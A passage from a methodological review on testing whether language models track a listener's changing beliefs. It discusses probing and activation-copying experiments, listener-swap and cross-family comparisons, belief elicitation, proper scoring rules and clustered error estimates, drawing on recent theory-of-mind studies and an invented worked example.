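A few studies come close to measuring how a model internally represents a listener's changing beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues read estimates of a user's flight preferences from inside Gemma, but those preferences were fixed. *Not One Belief* (2026) uses a probe over several turns of conversation, but it studies the model's own answers and confidence. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) also studies the model itself, checking after each turn which item it has secretly chosen by asking it in a separate copy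 of the conversation.

Prakash and colleagues' copying method would suit the missing experiment. A researcher could run the model on two versions of Alex's call, identical except that Alex misunderstands one sentence in the second, and copy the activations at his response from one version to the other. If the model tracks Alex's beliefs, Ben's next reply should change to fit what Alex believes in the version the activations came from.

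A model may not keep a running estimate of a listener's beliefs at all, which would make it difficult to choose where to look for one. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions that added, removed or moved objects. The text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At that point, probes on CodeLlama-13B correctly identified whether an object was in the box in question almost 90 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Probes for the location of every object the text had mentioned were right less than 30 per cent of the time, where chance is about 12. The model seems to collect the relevant facts only once the unfinished sentence names the box.

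If models handle beliefs in the same way, they work out what the partner thinks from the transcript when they need it, rather than storing anything like the partner belief in CRSA. This could still count as tracking, since the next words would depend on an up-to-date estimate. But a probe applied at the end of each of Alex's messages might not detect his beliefs, even if the model then uses them in its reply.

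A direction found in short prompts may also change its meaning over a longer conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an intervention that shifted a model's yes-or-no answers about chakras one way with no earlier conversation and the opposite way after a full one. The effects were more consistent for questions about consciousness. Researchers would therefore need to test an intervention on the model's representation of a partner's beliefs at several points in the dialogue, because one that works at the second turn could have the reverse effect at the tenth.

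## How can an evaluation tell belief tracking from other causes of success?

Researchers can't inspect the activations of most commercial models, but they can control the information each partner has and check whether the speaker's words change with it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites two requirements for a valid test of theory of mind. The other person's mental state must differ from the model's own knowledge, and the test must rule out simpler processes, such as keyword matching.

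### A procedure

1. List the possible private meanings and targets before any dialogue begins, and draw each listener's knowledge at random.
2. Before the first turn and after every later one, copy the conversation and ask the listener in the copy how probable each target is. The real conversation continues without the question, so the question can't influence it.
3. At the same points, ask a copy of the speaker how probable the listener finds each target.
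4. Score the listener's probabilities against the true target, which gives the information gain. Score the speaker's estimate against the listener's probabilities.
5. Repeat the dialogues with one thing changed at a time, and compare what the speaker says next.

Nobody can copy a human listener, so researchers studying people should leave the questions out of some dialogues and check that these proceed as the others do.

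The two scores in the fourth step can disagree sharply, because only the score against the listener's own probabilities rewards a speaker for noticing a misunderstanding. Suppose there are two baskets, and the listener gives the right one a probability of only 0.2. One speaker correctly estimates 0.2, while a second assumes the listener has understood and estimates 0.9. The second speaker does better against the true basket, with a log loss of 0.15 bits compared with 2.32 for the first. The first speaker does better against the listener's own probabilities, where the loss is $-\sum_y L(y)\log_2 \hat{L}(y)$ and $\hat{L}$ is the speaker's estimate of $L$, with 0.72 bits compared with 2.69 for the second.

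In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure. Pairs of language model agents held 160 negotiations over five issues, and each agent had a private table showing how many points every outcome was worth. The researchers then had one model read the fixed transcripts and answer 2,880 questions about them. In one comparison, they changed only the reader's own table. The reader named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6 per cent of the time when its own priorities matched the partner's, and 51.6 per cent when they were opposed. It was partly projecting its own priorities onto the partner, so a test in which speaker and listener usually want or know the same things will overstate belief tracking.

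The agents also correctly predicted what their partner believed about them 72.5 per cent of the time, although the partner's belief was right only 51.2 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents track the conversation better than the mental states behind it. The 72.5 per cent is the relevant figure for tracking a listener's beliefs, and an agent that assumed its partner had read it correctly would have scored only 51.2 per cent. But the same model produced both the predictions and the beliefs from the same transcript, so some of the agreement may come from its giving similar answers to similar questions.

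### What each comparison can rule out

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the stored partner belief with a uniform one | The language model, prompt and candidate utterances | The rest of the program produced the success |
| Shuffles the earlier turns | The words | Familiar words or topics were enough |
| Gives two listeners different knowledge | The visible task | One good description suits everybody |
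| Swaps the listener midway | The speaker and its history | The speaker shortens its messages on a schedule |
| Brings in a listener from another model family, or a person | The speaker and the task | Copies of one model share associations |
| Fixes the length of messages | The number of words | The speaker succeeds by saying more |

The first comparison requires a program that stores a partner belief, as CRSA does. For a language model alone, the nearest equivalent is to intervene on its activations. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar check. The researchers held a model's observations fixed, altered its stored beliefs and counted how often the predicted action changed. Reversing confident beliefs had large effects, while reversing uncertain ones had very little effect. This is some evidence that the beliefs matter, though moving a belief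 from 0.1 to 1 is also a bigger change than moving it from 0.45 to 1. The test is uninformative when the stored belief is already nearly uniform, as in the medical CRSA experiment.

Shuffling has a similar limit. It is a useful test only when order matters, for example when "Got it" comes before a correction in one version and after it in the other. Shuffling someone's flight choices should not change what an ideal learner concludes about their preferences.

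Comparing two listeners is the most direct test. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) explains why in RSA terms: a listener whose prior strongly favours one meaning can understand a message that leaves another listener uncertain. Human experiments make this comparison with invented names. In work that Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus (2016) review in *What's in a Name?*, speakers learned names for novel creatures, and their partners knew only some of those names. Speakers mostly used a name by itself when their partner knew it, and added a description when their partner didn't know it or when they were unsure. Researchers can therefore infer a speaker's estimate of what the partner knows from the form the speaker chooses, without asking.

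Swapping the listener tests whether the speaker connects shared history with the right person. Horton and Brennan (2016), in *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions*, describe a tangram experiment in which partners changed after four rounds and later reunited. One pair had settled on "the bell bottomed jumper" for a figure. With a new partner, the same speaker said it looked "like maybe a person jumping in the air" and offered a candle as an alternative. The new pair settled on "anchor", but when the first partners reunited, they went straight back to bell bottoms. The reunion is worth copying in tests of models, because a speaker that starts afresh after every change would give the old partner a long description too.

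Even this pattern doesn't require a model of the partner. *Stick or Switch* describes an alternative in which speakers associate a label with a particular person, whose presence then reminds them of it. A new partner who already knows the label can separate the two accounts, because the speaker has no memory linking the label to that partner. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus describe speakers who learned names with one partner and then heard that a new partner had learned them too. These speakers avoided using unshared names without a description nearly as well as speakers who kept the same partner, but they added more descriptions, which suggests that they were less certain.

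A language model's score after a swap can be misleading. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), erasing one negotiator's memory each round worsened coordination for most models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better, and Qwen 3.5 Flash did much better when the partners' goals were fully compatible, apparently because starting over let it abandon a poor early deal. The evaluator should therefore check the remaining partner's first message after the swap as well as the final score.

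Changing the listener's model family can also change the listener's skill and how much the models communicate. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested mixed teams at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. These scores give no sign that either model depended on being paired with itself, but a stronger teammate could hide such a dependence. In the bomb-defusal game of *GPTNT* (2026), models on average spent more of the game sending messages when their partner came from another model class. A cross-family test should therefore hold the amount of text constant, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with token budgets.

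A solo test should come before any of these comparisons. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) gave each model a whole maze, then the same maze split into two partial maps, and then gave two copies of the model one partial map each. About a third of the models, working alone, did significantly worse with the two partial maps than with the whole maze, so having a partner did not cause that loss.

### An invented example

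The numbers in this example are invented. A speaker must get a listener to pick one of four figures. Half the listeners know the figure's nickname, and each listener has made clear earlier in the conversation whether they know it. The speaker can use the nickname alone or add a description. Listeners succeed 95 per cent of the time with a description or a nickname they know, and 25 per cent of the time with only a nickname they don't know. Each model takes part in 100 dialogues with each kind of listener.

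| Invented results | Older model | Newer model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a description for listeners who know the nickname | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Adds a description for listeners who don't | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Success with listeners who know it | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Success with listeners who don't | 53% | 88% | 88% |
| Overall success | 74% | 91.5% | 91.5% |

The newer model's success rate is 17.5 points higher than the older one's, but it describes the figure equally often to both kinds of listener. It gives descriptions more often than the older model did, and there is no evidence that it tracks listeners' beliefs. The adaptive model has the same success rate as the newer one, but how often it describes the figure differs by 80 points depending on what the listener knows. If the conversations differ in nothing else, that difference is good evidence for the behavioural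 claim. With 100 dialogues per group, the newer model's difference of zero has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test could have missed a small amount of adaptation.

The speaker's separate estimate of whether each listener knows the nickname helps explain the newer model's failure. If the model assigns a 90 per cent chance to informed listeners and a 10 per cent chance to the others, it has the information but doesn't use it. If it assigns 50 per cent to everyone, it didn't distinguish between the two groups in the first place.

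Limiting the length of the speaker's messages would make success itself more informative. Suppose each listener knows the nickname of one of two figures, and the speaker has room to describe only one. An adaptive speaker describes the unfamiliar figure, and its listeners identify 95 per cent of figures, compared with 77.5 per cent when the speaker chooses at random which figure to describe.

### A real case that resembles it

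In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied what a listener knew and valued while keeping the task the same. A persuader had to get the listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. Revealing two particular facts would lead the listener to choose it, but revealing everything would lead to a different choice. In some cases the persuader could see the listener's knowledge and values, and in others it had to ask about them.

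| Success rate | Knowledge hidden | Knowledge shown |
|---|---|---|
| o3, with a rational bot as listener | 6% | 65% |
| People, with the same bot | 29% | 22% |
| o3, with people playing the listener | 51% | 66% |
| People, with people playing the listener | 34% | 35% |

Only the right facts could persuade the bot, and disclosing facts at random would succeed at most about 10 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, could evidently use information about the bot's knowledge when the prompt supplied it, but failed in the hidden condition, where it had to find that information itself. In that condition, o3 succeeded 6 per cent of the time with the bot and 51 per cent with human listeners, although it asked the humans only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or valued. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the bot in only 2 per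 cent of the games with humans.

o3 scored higher with people than with the bot largely because of how the people behaved. They sometimes volunteered what they wanted to know, and they could accept the persuader's proposal when it was as good for them as their first choice, whereas the bot always kept its first choice. The researchers acknowledge that o3's failure with the bot might reflect weak planning or a poor fit with such an unhelpful partner. Newer models may also do better. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) found that models released before mid-2025 failed tasks that required acting on others' mental states, while more recent ones reached human level at modelling what others know.

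### Ways of asking for a belief

An evaluator can estimate a model's belief from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, a percentage it states, a forced choice between answers, or the bets it accepts. Answer probabilities are precise, but they also reflect how natural each wording is, and many commercial models don't provide them. Stated percentages work with any model, though a review cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found them less reliable and more overconfident than answer probabilities. A forced choice shows only which answer the model considers most likely. Bets can narrow a belief to a range. If a model accepts a bet worth taking only when the event's probability is above 20 per cent, but refuses one that requires a probability above 33 per cent, its belief should lie between the two.

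*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) compared several of these methods on kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. Nine models each answered 16 questions about every case. Some questions asked for a probability, and others posed equivalent decisions in different words. For example, a model should act at the same 20 per cent threshold whether the prompt states that threshold, treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or offers a bet that wins four points or loses one.

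For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so a stated percentage is a reasonable default for strong models. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt called the decision a bet. That could reflect caution about betting rather than a different belief, so bets seem a poor way to measure weaker models' beliefs. These questions were about facts, however, and a model may be worse at reporting what a partner thinks.

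The wording and timing of the question matter too. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for the probability in a separate context that mentions no actions or payoffs, so that the decision doesn't influence the answer, and averages five answers. But Smolin and Wilder found, in two models, that about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from the reasoning the model had just written. An evaluator who wants to learn what a speaker believed when it chose its words should therefore keep that reasoning in the copied context.

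The belief a speaker model states about its listener may not be the one that guided its choice of words. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a way to check. Among dialogues in which the speaker reports a 60 per cent chance that the listener knows a nickname, it may still use the nickname alone more often with listeners who do know it. If so, its choice reflects information that its report left out.

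### Scoring the reports

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's actual belief gives the best expected score. Log loss is proper because a speaker who believes with probability $p$ that the listener knows the nickname, and reports $q$, expects a loss of $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is lowest when $q=p$. The Brier score, the squared difference between the report and the outcome (1 or 0), is also proper and, unlike log loss, can't become infinite. The absolute difference is not proper. With a belief of 0.7, it gives an expected loss of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so training a model on it would teach overconfidence.

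A speaker can be calibrated without telling its listeners apart. It is calibrated if, among the cases where it reports 70 per cent, the listener knows the nickname 70 per cent of the time. If half the listeners know the nickname, a speaker that always reports 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about any of them. The reader in the negotiation study comes close to this. Averaged over questions about partners' priorities, its confidence was about 53 per cent and its accuracy about 54 per cent. But its confidence averaged 53.7 per cent when it was right and 52.0 per cent when it was wrong, so confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Evaluators should report a proper score alongside calibration, because the score also rewards telling listeners apart.

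### Counting dialogues instead of turns

Sixteen turns from one dialogue aren't sixteen independent pieces of evidence, since one early misunderstanding can affect all the later turns. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for the loss of information, the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n}-1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of turns per dialogue and $\rho$ is the correlation between turns in the same dialogue. If 50 dialogues have 16 turns each and $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is 5.5. The 800 turns give as much information as about 145 independent ones, and the true margin of error is 2.3 times the one calculated by treating all turns as independent.

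Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, analyzed 202 conversations between people and language models. Of 65 associations that looked significant when every turn counted separately, 30 were no longer significant after allowing for the dependence between turns in a conversation. That share will vary, since only four users produced all the conversations, and the two methods mostly agreed on three public collections. Evaluators can account for the dependence by resampling whole dialogues when they estimate the margin of error. They can also use the clustered standard errors that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends, which grow as scores within a group become more alike.

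Dialogues can also share causes. Li and colleagues resampled whole negotiations, but the 160 negotiations used only 40 scenarios, so an odd scenario could affect several of them. Moore and colleagues allowed for differences among participants and among scenarios. Testing one model on more dialogues can't support a claim about language models in general, because that requires a sample of models.

### Should a test match behaviour or computation?

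Given the choice between matching people's answers and matching the computation behind them, Hu and colleagues favour computation.

The best argument for relying on behaviour is that a patient benefits from an explanation that fits what she has understood, whatever calculation produced it. Behavioural tests can also show more than whether a model's answers are correct. Smolin and Wilder inferred one number per case from some of a model's choices and used it to predict others. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate in subject areas and framings that hadn't been used to fit the method. On this view, a belief that reliably predicts new choices counts as a belief, even if the network stores it in a way that no brain does.

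The best argument for examining how a model computes its answers is that no test can cover every conversation. Knowing the model's method would help predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar listener. A passing score may not reveal that method. Hu and colleagues imagine a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use for self-recognition, without recognizing itself. A developer can also train a model on the test items it failed, which raises the score but may leave the method unchanged.

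In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o uses a consistent method, even if it differs from the human one. In November 2024 they asked it whether a character would open a nearby box or a distant basket, given his tastes and his beliefs about the fruit inside. They then posed the same problem as a choice between a film starting in five minutes and one starting in 90. GPT-4o's answers resembled those of a human-like model in both versions, but its predictions for matching cases correlated at only 0.48. This is evidence against a single general method, although a consistent reasoner might also weigh a long wait differently from a walk of 50 steps.

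Hu and colleagues warn that failing a test also may not show that a model can't track beliefs. Models that pass a false-belief test often fail when the bag in the story becomes transparent, but people also do worse on that version. Hu and colleagues recommend comparing models with people and controlling for whatever else a test requires, such as understanding transparency.

The two standards are closer in practice than they sound, because Muchovej and colleagues drew conclusions about computation entirely from behaviour. The listener comparisons do the same on a smaller scale. Each rules out a method that would give the same answers in an ordinary game, but they can't identify the method the model uses. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, had to examine attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B to find that a general mechanism for detecting divergence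 produces some of the model's correct answers.

Hu and colleagues suggest RSA as one benchmark for computation, and *Assertion and Belief* shows how a model can fail it. When an RSA listener hears a sentence, it accepts exactly the situations in which its own imagined speaker would say it. The models' listeners accepted some situations in which their speakers would never have used the sentence, and rejected some in which their speakers would have used it. Such a model doesn't interpret words by RSA's rule, but it might still pass every listener comparison in the table.
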